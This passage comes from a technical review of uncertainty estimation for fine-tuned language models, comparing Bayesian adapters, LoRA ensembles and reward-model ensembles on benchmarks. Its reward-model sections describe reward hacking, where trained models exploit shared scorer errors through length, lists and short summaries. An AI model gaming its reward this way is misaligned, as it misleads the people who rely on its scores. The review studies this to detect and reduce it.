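2. Place a Gaussian prior over the adapter's weights, with mean zero and variance 1/λ.
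3. Estimate the curvature F, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. To save memory, approximate F for each matrix by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
4. Use a Gaussian centred on θ̂ as the posterior, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
5. For each new input, replace the network with a linear approximation, f(θ) ≈ f(θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂). Here f gives the raw scores (logits) and J lists how fast each score changes with each weight.
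6. The logits now follow a Gaussian with mean f(θ̂) and covariance JΣJᵀ.
7. Draw sets of logits from this Gaussian, convert each set to probabilities and average them.

Suppose an adapter has a single weight and λ is 1. If the curvature is 99, the weight's variance is 0.01. If the curvature is zero, the data provide no information about the weight, so its variance stays at the prior value of 1. Suppose also that, for a yes-or-no question, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes by 2 for every unit of weight. The variance of that difference is then 0.04 in the first case and 4 in the second. If the fine-tuned model scores "yes" 3 higher than "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Averaging over the weight's possible values leaves the probability at 0.95 in the first case but lowers it to 0.87 in the second. The method therefore reduces confidence most where an answer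 depends on weights that the data did not determine well, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

The main drawback is the memory and computation required. For A in the earlier example, the full curvature matrix has about 1.1 billion entries, while its two Kronecker factors have 16.8 million. Even these take a lot of memory, according to Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, and Laplace-LoRA has to compress them further. It also has to find J by computing gradients for every new input. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, measured its prediction time at 4.4 times that of an ordinary adapter. In the Bayesian Adaptation Gym tests, Laplace-LoRA's peak memory during prediction grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

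J has one row for each possible answer. That is manageable for a question with four options, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

### Learning the noise during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA measures the uncertainty of weights that are already final. BLoB, short for "Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation" (Wang and colleagues, 2024), learns the weights and their uncertainty together. Each entry of A has a mean and a standard deviation, and each training step uses a new random draw:

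A = A_μ + A_σ × ε

where ε is standard normal noise. B is an ordinary learned matrix. The training objective is the variational one described for dropout.

BLoB trains the adapter with noise in its weights, so training can also move the means to values where small changes do little harm. BLoB can therefore become more accurate than an ordinary adapter, whereas Laplace-LoRA leaves the trained adapter unchanged. Learning the standard deviations increases the number of trainable parameters by about 40 per cent. The noise in each weight is independent, so BLoB cannot represent a case in which two weights are uncertain but the data determine their sum.

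ScalaBL, the method that Samplawski and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes a much smaller part of the adapter random:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Here s is a list of r random numbers, each of which sets the strength of one component of the adapter. At rank 8, each adapted matrix needs 16 extra numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each component. BLoB needs 28,672 for a layer with 3,584 inputs. This saving made it possible to apply ScalaBL to a model with 32 billion weights, whereas earlier work had used models with 7 billion. However, every draw combines the same eight learned components, so the method can represent uncertainty about how strong they should be but not about what they should do. The learned masks that Zhang and colleagues use have the same limitation.

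Training-free Bayesianization, or TFB (Shi and colleagues, 2025), adds noise to a trained adapter. It searches for the highest noise level at which the average loss on a chosen set of examples stays within a tolerance, which is 0.3 per cent in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym. The effect of noise in A is proportional to the size of B, so TFB uses less noise in the directions that B amplifies.

The method takes little compute, but its spread is hard to interpret as a posterior. Someone chooses the tolerance, and duplicating every example would leave the average loss, and therefore the noise, unchanged. Osband and colleagues made the same objection to dropout. In Laplace-LoRA, by contrast, the curvature adds up over the examples, so the posterior narrows as the data grow.

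Lin and colleagues make both A and B random in their method, Bayesian-LoRA. Each depends on a small random matrix, which learned projections expand to full size. The idea comes from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a random function by a few reference values. A small network called a normalizing flow reshapes the Gaussian noise so that the posterior can have a more complicated form. If the randomness shrinks to zero, the result is an ordinary adapter.

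Bayesian-LoRA adds about 0.42 million trainable weights to the ordinary adapter's 4.48 million and takes 1.23 times as long to train. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, removing the flow, which makes the posterior more flexible, reduced accuracy from 81.6 to 79.0 per cent but raised the calibration error only from 5.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The added flexibility seems to have improved accuracy more than calibration.

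All these methods use one distribution of adapters for every input. C-LoRA adds modules that estimate uncertainty separately for each input. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, use a small extra network to scale the noise in A:

variance of a weight w = c(x) × w²

where c(x) depends on the input x. On eight sets of common-sense and science questions, BaLoRA made Llama 3 8B more accurate than an ordinary adapter every time, for example 78.6 compared with 71.2 per cent on ARC-Challenge. Coscia and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which discourages overfitting. But the noise in a layer's output also grows with the size of the layer's inputs, and large inputs need not be unfamiliar ones.

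### Results with Llama 2

The designers of these methods have mostly tested them on multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, then tested it on other OpenBookQA questions and on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The table's columns for unfamiliar subjects show averages over these four exam subjects. Calibration error is in percentage points, and loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

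| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | Calibration error | Loss (bits) | Unfamiliar subjects, accuracy | Calibration error | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 77.7 | 9.8 | 1.02 | 42.2 | 35.5 | 2.99 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7 | 7.2 | 0.97 | 43.3 | 18.2 | 2.03 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 42.7 | 17.2 | 2.01 |
| BLoB | 81.5 | 3.8 | 0.72 | 42.9 | 19.2 | 2.58 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 43.1 | 15.2 | 1.84 |

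All three Bayesian methods improved on the ordinary adapter. On familiar questions, BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA also had a clearly lower loss than temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number.

The results on unfamiliar subjects are less impressive than the fall in calibration error suggests. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits. BLoB did worse than that, even though its most probable answer was right 43 per cent of the time. Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling were about level with it, and only Bayesian-LoRA was better.

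Low calibration error does not by itself mean that a method forecasts well. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. With a small training set, Bayesian-LoRA reduced calibration error on this task from 30.8 to 4.9 points, the lowest of any method. But its loss was about 1.14 bits, worse than the 1 bit from always giving each word a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling had a loss of 0.98 bits. Bayesian-LoRA also trains with label smoothing, which discourages full confidence, so the posterior may not account for all of its gain in calibration.

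### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Comparisons run by the designers of different methods are hard to combine. Samplawski and colleagues therefore built the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, which runs the main methods in the same program, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on related models that also accept images. Every method that needs sampling uses ten samples. The benchmark is not entirely neutral, since four of its five authors also worked on ScalaBL.

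They found that fine-tuning an adapter improves accuracy little on the usual datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so a test on these questions mostly measures how well a method corrects the confidence of a model that already answers most of them correctly. They added tasks on which fine-tuning helps more, such as choosing the equation that matches a plot, where it raised the accuracy of the model's image-reading version from 67.3 to 96.6 per cent.

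The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on ARC-Challenge and on WinoGrande with 640 or 10,234 training examples.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, calibration error | WinoGrande 640, accuracy | Calibration error | Loss (bits) | WinoGrande 10,234, calibration error | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 7.9 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 3.77 | 5.3 | 0.52 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 76.0 | 12.6 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 0.53 |
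| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 76.0 | 18.9 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 0.49 |
| BLoB | 3.0 | 77.1 | 10.8 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 76.1 | 12.5 | 0.93 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| TFB | 6.5 | 76.1 | 19.9 | 2.69 | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Ten separate adapters | 6.5 | 76.0 | 19.8 | 2.60 | 5.2 | 0.52 |

Bayesian adapters are better calibrated than ordinary ones mainly when training data are scarce. With 640 examples, the ordinary adapter was badly overconfident, and BLoB halved the calibration error. With 10,234 examples, every method had nearly the same loss, and the differences in calibration were small. The larger dataset may have determined most of what the adapter needed to learn, although a simpler explanation is that more data prevented overfitting.

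A posterior is not necessary for good calibration. Temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB on ARC-Challenge and had the lowest loss on the small WinoGrande set. However, it had an advantage on WinoGrande because the benchmark provides a separate validation set of 30,164 labelled examples for fitting the temperature, and someone with that many labels would normally train on them. The comparison on ARC-Challenge is fairer because its validation set has only 299 examples.

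Laplace-LoRA's results varied the most. On ARC-Challenge it answered 87.9 per cent of questions correctly, so its calibration error of 42.9 points must come mainly from underconfidence. On the easier ARC questions, its calibration error rose from 5.0 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 40.8 for the largest. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and a different prior might correct much of this miscalibration. But the good results with Llama 2 evidently do not carry over to newer models without retuning.

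Temperature scaling also worked well on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the smallest Qwen3 model answered exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. The average loss across the five subjects was 2.48 bits for the ordinary adapter, 1.82 with temperature scaling and 1.80 with BLoB. In the Llama 2 tests, temperature scaling did better than BLoB on unfamiliar subjects. In the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, temperature scaling worked much less well on severely corrupted images.

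Unlike temperature scaling, averaging over adapters can change which answer is most probable, and there is some evidence that this improves accuracy. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the 8-billion-weight model answered 51.3 per cent of questions correctly with an ordinary adapter, 56.9 per cent with BLoB and 58.4 per cent with ScalaBL. The test has only 315 questions, and TFB and Laplace-LoRA brought no improvement. Still, a posterior should help in this kind of case, because the model has little information about the task and fewer than 1,500 examples to learn from.

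### Better calibration without a measure of ignorance

Lin and colleagues say that the spread of their sampled adapters encodes epistemic uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues make much the same claim about their masks. The usual evidence is lower calibration error and loss. Both metrics are computed from the averaged forecast, which can improve even if the disagreement among samples doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

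In the Laplace example, averaging over a score with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.87. Dividing the score by a temperature of about 1.6 also gives 0.87, so both methods have the same calibration error and loss on this question. The sampled models have a mutual information of about 0.18 bits, whereas the temperature-scaled model has none because it is a single model. If fine-tuning makes a model overconfident, almost any noise in the weights will pull its probabilities towards the middle and improve its calibration, even if the noise is no larger where the model lacks knowledge.

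The smallest Qwen3 model is an extreme example. After training on 640 WinoGrande examples, BLoB had learned nothing useful, but its calibration error was only 1.6 points because it gave every answer a probability near 0.5 and was right 50.1 per cent of the time on these two-option questions. Its loss was 1.00 bits. The ordinary adapter got 57.4 per cent right but was far too confident, with a calibration error of 40.1 points.

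A better test would examine how a method ranks questions. On two-option questions, temperature scaling leaves the order of the model's confidence unchanged, so it cannot improve the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. A Bayesian adapter that did improve it would be adding information about individual questions. A higher AUROC still would not separate ignorance from ambiguity, a limit it shares with any score on questions with several good answers. To test for that separation, researchers would have to check whether mutual information is high on questions the fine-tuning data did not settle and low on questions that are merely ambiguous.

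### Tests of the disagreement itself

The noise test in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym comes closer to measuring ignorance, but it still uses the averaged forecast. The model answered yes-or-no questions about medical scans with increasing amounts of random noise. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter's forecasts still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain, as they should be. Temperature scaling was again competitive, so the test does not show that the lower certainty came from disagreement between adapters. Noise also makes the questions inherently harder to answer, so some of the added uncertainty should be aleatoric.

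In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next, and it can base that choice directly on disagreement. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of matching plots to equations. In each round, they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. The score was mutual information for the Bayesian methods and the entropy of the forecast for the ordinary and temperature-scaled adapters.

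All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower loss than the ordinary adapter. ScalaBL did especially well. BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, though it is usually better calibrated, so a method's rank on calibration does not predict how useful its disagreement will be.

These results are the benchmark's best evidence for the value of disagreement, but they do not isolate its effect, because the methods differ both in how they choose examples and in how they learn from them. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL did well because its small random part prevents overfitting when there are few examples. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing ScalaBL trained on examples chosen by mutual information, by entropy and at random.

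BaLoRA's designers report a more direct result from materials science, one that tests the spread of predictions as well as their average. They fine-tuned a model to predict the band gap, an electronic property, of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. The spread of BaLoRA's predictions correlated more strongly with the model's errors than the spread of an ensemble of ordinary adapters did. But the model predicts a single number for each crystal, so the result is only indirect evidence about language, where one question can have several right answers.

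### From multiple choice to open-ended text

Most of these tests take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. A single run of each sampled adapter then gives its complete predictive distribution, so the mutual information is easy to calculate. This is harder for open-ended questions, which have no short list of possible answers.

Lin and colleagues did test Bayesian-LoRA on longer text. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reduced the loss from 2.52 to 2.39 bits per token using two draws. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning. In the table, loss and calibration error are measured on the reasoning text, and accuracy on the final answers.

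| Method | Loss (bits) | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.12 | 12.2 | 49.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.83 | 10.7 | 49.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.17 | 7.1 | 49.8 |
| BLoB | 1.75 | 8.4 | 47.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.74 | 5.8 | 51.1 |

Here temperature scaling helped much less than the Bayesian methods did, unlike in the multiple-choice tests. The same was true of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, where temperature scaling hardly changed the calibration error. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a better argument for Bayesian adapters than the multiple-choice results. But the figures describe averaged token probabilities, which can be well calibrated for the next word of a solution without indicating that the final answer is wrong.

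To measure disagreement about whole answers, a program would have to keep the same adapter throughout each answer, as it would with a dropout mask. BaLoRA needs particular care because it saves computation by adding noise to a layer's output for each input instead of drawing a set of weights. In a language model, each token is a separate input to the layer, so no single adapter produces the answer unless the program reuses the same noise throughout.

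The program would also need several answers from each adapter. With ten adapters and ten answers from each, it would have to generate 100 answers to every question and group them by meaning, whereas a multiple-choice question takes ten short runs.

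## Ensembles of fine-tuned copies of one base model

A Bayesian adapter uses one training run to produce a distribution of adapters. A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the same base model several times and compare the copies, as in a deep ensemble. Each copy learns from the same examples in a different random order, and if the copies use adapters, each adapter also starts from different random values. Like draws from a Bayesian adapter, the copies can disagree only about what fine-tuning from that base left undetermined.

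### What sharing the frozen weights saves

Fine-tuning every weight produces a complete model for each copy, whereas adapters let all the copies share one set of frozen weights. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) report that LLaMA 13B, a Meta model from 2023, takes up 25 gigabytes on disk and an adapter 30 megabytes. Five full copies would need 125 gigabytes, while one base model with five adapters would need about 25.2. Loading another full model takes 6 seconds, and swapping in another adapter takes 0.1 seconds.

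Adapters save much less computation, because every copy must still process every question. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024), an ensemble of 16 image classifiers with a shared base had about a fourteenth of the weights of 16 full copies and used about a ninth of the memory for predictions. It also processed single images more than five times as fast. Training took as long as it did for the full copies, about half an hour per pass through the data on one graphics processor.

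Copies can even share every layer except the last. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fits ten scoring models into 9.3 gigabytes, instead of roughly 90, by training a separate final layer for each on one frozen Gemma 2B model. Each copy has 2,048 trainable weights and can differ from the others only in how it combines the same internal features. This may be too little for a new task. When Wang and colleagues trained only final layers, the ensemble answered 52 per cent of the everyday reasoning questions in CommonsenseQA correctly, compared with 83 per cent for an ensemble of adapters.

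### What adapter ensembles improve

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, while Monte Carlo dropout with five passes was only marginally better than a single adapter. Larger ensembles, with up to 20 adapters, improved the results further, but each extra adapter helped less than the one before.

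Averaging did not eliminate severe overconfidence. On exam questions in science and mathematics, the five-adapter ensemble was right 41 per cent of the time, but its loss was 5.8 bits, far worse than the 2 bits from an even guess among four options. The adapters had been trained for 20 epochs on only 411 examples. A very strong penalty on the size of the adapter matrix B prevented this growth in loss.

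When Wang and colleagues limited overfitting in other ways, by stopping training early or strongly penalising predictions that differed from the base model's, the copies could stay too similar for the ensemble to outperform a single adapter. How much the copies disagree therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the training examples leave undetermined.

The order of the training examples contributed more to the ensemble's performance on CommonsenseQA than the adapters' random initializations did, although either was enough by itself. Fort and colleagues found the reverse for networks trained from scratch. One likely reason for the difference is that all the adapted copies start with the base model's predictions.

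### What disagreement showed about hard questions

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, examined both the copies' average forecast and the disagreement among them. They fine-tuned five adapters for Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, or on MMLU exam questions in the social sciences or STEM.

They treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior and the pretrained model as the prior. In practice, this means adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

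(λ/2) × Σ ‖BA‖²

where the sum runs over the adapted matrices and a larger λ keeps the copies closer to the base. The prior is centred on one set of pretrained weights, so the resulting posterior leaves out any doubt about how pretraining might have turned out.

After fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, the copies disagreed more about MMLU questions than about new CommonsenseQA questions, as one would expect. The ensemble trained on STEM questions instead tended to have higher mutual information on new STEM questions than on social science or CommonsenseQA questions, which it had not trained on. Balabanov and Linander interpret this as a sign that STEM is inherently difficult for the model to learn. Both MMLU training sets were small, but the ensemble trained on social science behaved more as expected, so a lack of examples probably does not fully explain the result.

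The copies trained on CommonsenseQA answered many STEM questions wrongly with high entropy but low mutual information, meaning that each copy spread its probability over several answers and the copies did so in similar ways. The usual decomposition classes this uncertainty as aleatoric, although each question has one right answer. Balabanov and Linander accept that label because they count the limits of a model's design as aleatoric, such as a language model that may be unable to work out the square root of 123456789. But a better-trained model might answer many of the STEM questions correctly, so someone using the copies' disagreement to detect missing knowledge would have missed these errors.

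As the copies trained past the point of lowest loss, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, rose more on the STEM questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Training longer might therefore make disagreement a better sign of error, but it would also make each copy more overconfident.

### Adapters, full copies and Laplace-LoRA

Mühlematter and colleagues compared ensembles of copies with small adapters to ensembles of copies in which every weight can change, using images, sounds and text. In both kinds of ensemble, the copies started from one pretrained network. Calibration error in the table is in percentage points.

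| Task and number of copies | One adapter, accuracy | Calibration error | Full copies, accuracy | Calibration error | Adapter copies, accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 16 | 79.6 | 1.4 | 79.8 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Skin lesions, 16 | 83.2 | 8.5 | 85.8 | 10.5 | 88.0 | 3.7 |
| Plant and animal species, 4 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 49.6 | 19.9 | 49.3 | 4.5 |
| Environmental sounds, 8 | 88.0 | 4.3 | 91.3 | 2.7 | 91.1 | 2.1 |
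| Film reviews, 8 | 91.6 | 5.9 | 93.2 | 4.7 | 92.7 | 3.8 |

The adapter ensembles were better calibrated in every test and lost at most half a point of accuracy. But on all three image tasks, even a single adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of full copies. Much of the benefit on those tasks therefore seems to come from training few weights rather than from comparing copies.

On the skin images, the adapter copies also disagreed with each other more often than the full copies did. Mühlematter and colleagues conclude that adapters explore more of the plausible solutions. But more frequent disagreement is not necessarily a more accurate sign of uncertainty, and their test with unfamiliar images does not show whether it was here. They trained the networks on everyday objects and checked whether confidence was lower on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC for telling the two kinds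 of image apart was 0.90 for the adapter ensemble and 0.75 for the 16 full copies, but a single adapter, which has no other copies to disagree with, scored 0.86.

The film-review test also compared the ensemble with Laplace-LoRA, which estimates a posterior around one trained adapter. Laplace-LoRA classified 90.7 per cent of the reviews correctly, with a calibration error of 3.6 points and a loss of 0.36 bits. The ensemble of eight adapters was more accurate and had a lower loss (0.30 bits), with almost the same calibration error, and it made predictions more than ten times as fast. The ensemble's designers reported this result, and they used BERT, a small and old model. In the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, by contrast, separate adapters had no advantage over Laplace-LoRA on WinoGrande.

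### The variance that one base cannot show

Pretraining the same model again, with a different random start or different text, would produce a different base. Copies of one base leave out this source of variation. The law of total variance shows what they miss:

total variance = average variance within a base + variance between bases

Here the variance within a base is the spread among its fine-tuned copies, and the variance between bases is the spread of the bases' averages. For example, suppose pretraining could have produced either of two equally likely bases. On a yes-or-no question, copies of the first base give "yes" an average probability of 0.9, copies of the second give it 0.3, and the standard deviation among the copies of each base is 0.05. The variance within a base is 0.05² = 0.0025. Both averages are 0.3 away from their mean of 0.6, so the variance between bases is 0.3² = 0.09,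 and the total is 0.0925.

An analyst who has only the first base will see its copies cluster around 0.9, with a variance of 0.0025, under 3 per cent of the total. The analyst cannot tell from their answers that another base would have favoured "no". Copies of one base show, on average, about 0.014 of the 0.31 bits of mutual information, or roughly 5 per cent.

Training more copies doesn't help. The variance of the average forecast from M copies of one randomly chosen base is

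0.09 + 0.0025/M

With five copies it is 0.0905, barely less than with one. Five copies, each from its own independently pretrained base, would reduce it to 0.0185. As with repeated sampling, adding more copies of one base only gives a more precise estimate of how fine-tuning varies around that base.

The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the proportions. If the bases averaged 0.62 and 0.58 and the standard deviation among copies were 0.2, the variance among copies of one base would be 99 per cent of the total. The law holds in both cases, but only experiments can show which is more typical.

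A related result concerns errors rather than forecasts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study groups of J models that score answers. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all the models share and an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second equation. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the scores can recover it without further assumptions. If every model overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the models shared no error. Only outside information about the answer's quality can distinguish these cases.

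### Reward models as a test

Researchers have tested this limit most directly on reward models, which are networks trained to score answers by human preference. A typical reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the model's probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Developers use these scores to train chatbots or to choose the best of several answers. Either process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble would be especially useful if its members disagreed about exactly those answers.

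In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used ensembles of fine-tuned language models to choose which examples people should label next. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, this worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model.

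Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that explanation. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. The five versions of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text they saw. Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size:

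- In the first task, the models scored summaries of Reddit posts, based on human preferences.
- In the second, they scored a digital assistant's replies for helpfulness, also based on human preferences.
- In the third, they scored whether a news article supported a summary of it. These models learned from labelled single examples instead of preferences.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, for instance, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed when used to choose the best of many answers. When the largest models each chose the best summaries from sets of 64, they scored their own choices 2.88 on average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version scored those summaries 2.63, and models from other versions scored them 2.35.

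Copies of the same base therefore revealed 0.25 points of a 0.53-point drop, or 47 per cent. The same calculation for both preference tasks and all three model sizes gives between 27 and 59 per cent, with higher values for larger models. These percentages are not shares of variance, and the models from other versions are an imperfect standard. Still, fine-tuned copies missed a large part of the disagreement that a new pretraining seed exposed, though a much smaller part than in the invented example.

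### Gains from different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members came from five pretraining seeds and one whose members shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble's average score to choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than an ordinary one.

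| Task and size of the reward models | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
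| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model every time, and the gain from different pretraining seeds was 1.4 to 2.6 times as large as the gain from different fine-tuning seeds. The larger reward model that judged the answers was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models, using as the judge PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds still did better on summaries, but the difference on assistant replies was not significant.

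The results are weaker evidence that disagreement works as a warning sign. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, which penalises answers that the members disagree about. For the largest models with different pretraining seeds, this slightly lowered the win rate, from 90.0 to 89.5 per cent on summaries and from 81.6 to 79.7 per cent on replies. It helped on summaries for the smallest models. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors.

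When they used the scores to train a language model, the optimisation was stronger and reward hacking became visible. In some runs, the score used for training improved while the larger reward model rated the trained model's answers as worse. This was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles that used different pretraining seeds. With 770 million weights and the weakest restraint on training, the larger model gave the summaries an average score of 1.43 after training on one reward model, 1.56 with five fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with five pretraining seeds. With 3 billion weights, the two ensembles were almost level, at 2.36 and 2.37.

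### Errors that every member shared

On the news task, neither kind of ensemble helped much. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models gave high scores to very short summaries, which rarely contradict the article because they contain few claims. The summaries also contained fewer numbers as training went on.

The other two tasks had similar problems, even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. The assistant began to write about half its replies as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Every member of an ensemble rewarded these habits to some degree, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

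Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation pushes answers far from the training examples, where all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their five pretrained versions shared the same design, text collection and preference data. A new random seed changes none of these, so even the variance between the five versions misses some of the uncertainty.

Searching through more answers makes a shared error more harmful. Under certain assumptions about the errors, Afrin and Shihab show that choosing the best of K answers overstates the quality of the winner by at most

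√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from a constant error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. Here v limits the spread of the ensemble's average error. For 64 answers, the limit is about 2.9 times √v. Adding members reduces v only until the shared error is all that remains.

### Newer evidence from other base models

The T5 models are small and old, so the exact gains may not carry over to current reward models. More recent studies show that the choice of base model still matters, but they compare different model families rather than models pretrained with different seeds.

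Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Models based on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom more than those based on Gemma, which favoured words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

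Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities. They also trained reward models from both bases with identical data and settings, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable. An ensemble of fine-tuned Llama copies would probably share Llama's preference, and we could not tell from their agreement that the preference came from the base. But the two model families differ in much more than a random seed, so this gap cannot be compared directly with the one between T5 versions.

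Using several bases does not necessarily prevent reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when four language models judged its solutions correct. The four came from different developers and included the model itself. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

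### When the fine-tuning data are the main unknown

A defender of fine-tuned copies can reply that many users will never change the base model and need to know whether their own examples have taught it the task. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to send customer messages to the right department. The rules are internal, so no base model could have learned them in pretraining, but any good one can understand the messages. If the examples hardly mention gift-card refunds, the copies may send such messages to different departments. Their disagreement reveals a gap in the examples, and using a second base model would probably reveal little more.

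This reply works when the answer depends on rules or facts that only the fine-tuning examples supply, and when the base model can already interpret the inputs. Even then, agreement among the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the base model associates gift cards with marketing, all the copies may give the same answer in cases the examples don't settle.

The reply fails when the answer has to come from pretraining. Fine-tuning a medical chatbot on a few hundred well-written answers may teach it a style, but its knowledge of a rare drug interaction comes almost entirely from the base model, so all the copies will probably share the base model's mistakes. The Mistral results on STEM questions are a milder example, since all the copies lacked knowledge that CommonsenseQA could not supply.

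It can be hard to tell in advance which case applies. The Llama and Gemma results show that the base influences reward models' scores, even though these models learn human preferences from the fine-tuning data and so seem to be good candidates for the defence. A developer can check by fine-tuning several copies of at least two bases on the same examples, then comparing the variance within and between bases on realistic questions. A large variance between bases shows that copies of one base are not enough. A small variance is harder to interpret, because the bases may have learned the task equally well, or they may all have learned the same shortcut, as the reward models that favoured short news summaries did. To tell which happened, the developer needs answers that someone has checked independently.

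## Disagreement between separately trained models

Copies of one base model cannot show what a different pretraining run would have produced, and few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model several times for comparison. A cheaper option is to compare existing models. Meta, Google, Alibaba and other developers each chose their own training text, network design and fine-tuning, so an analyst can ask all their models the same question and treat the answers as a rough sample of what plausible models would give.

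### What the substitute assumes

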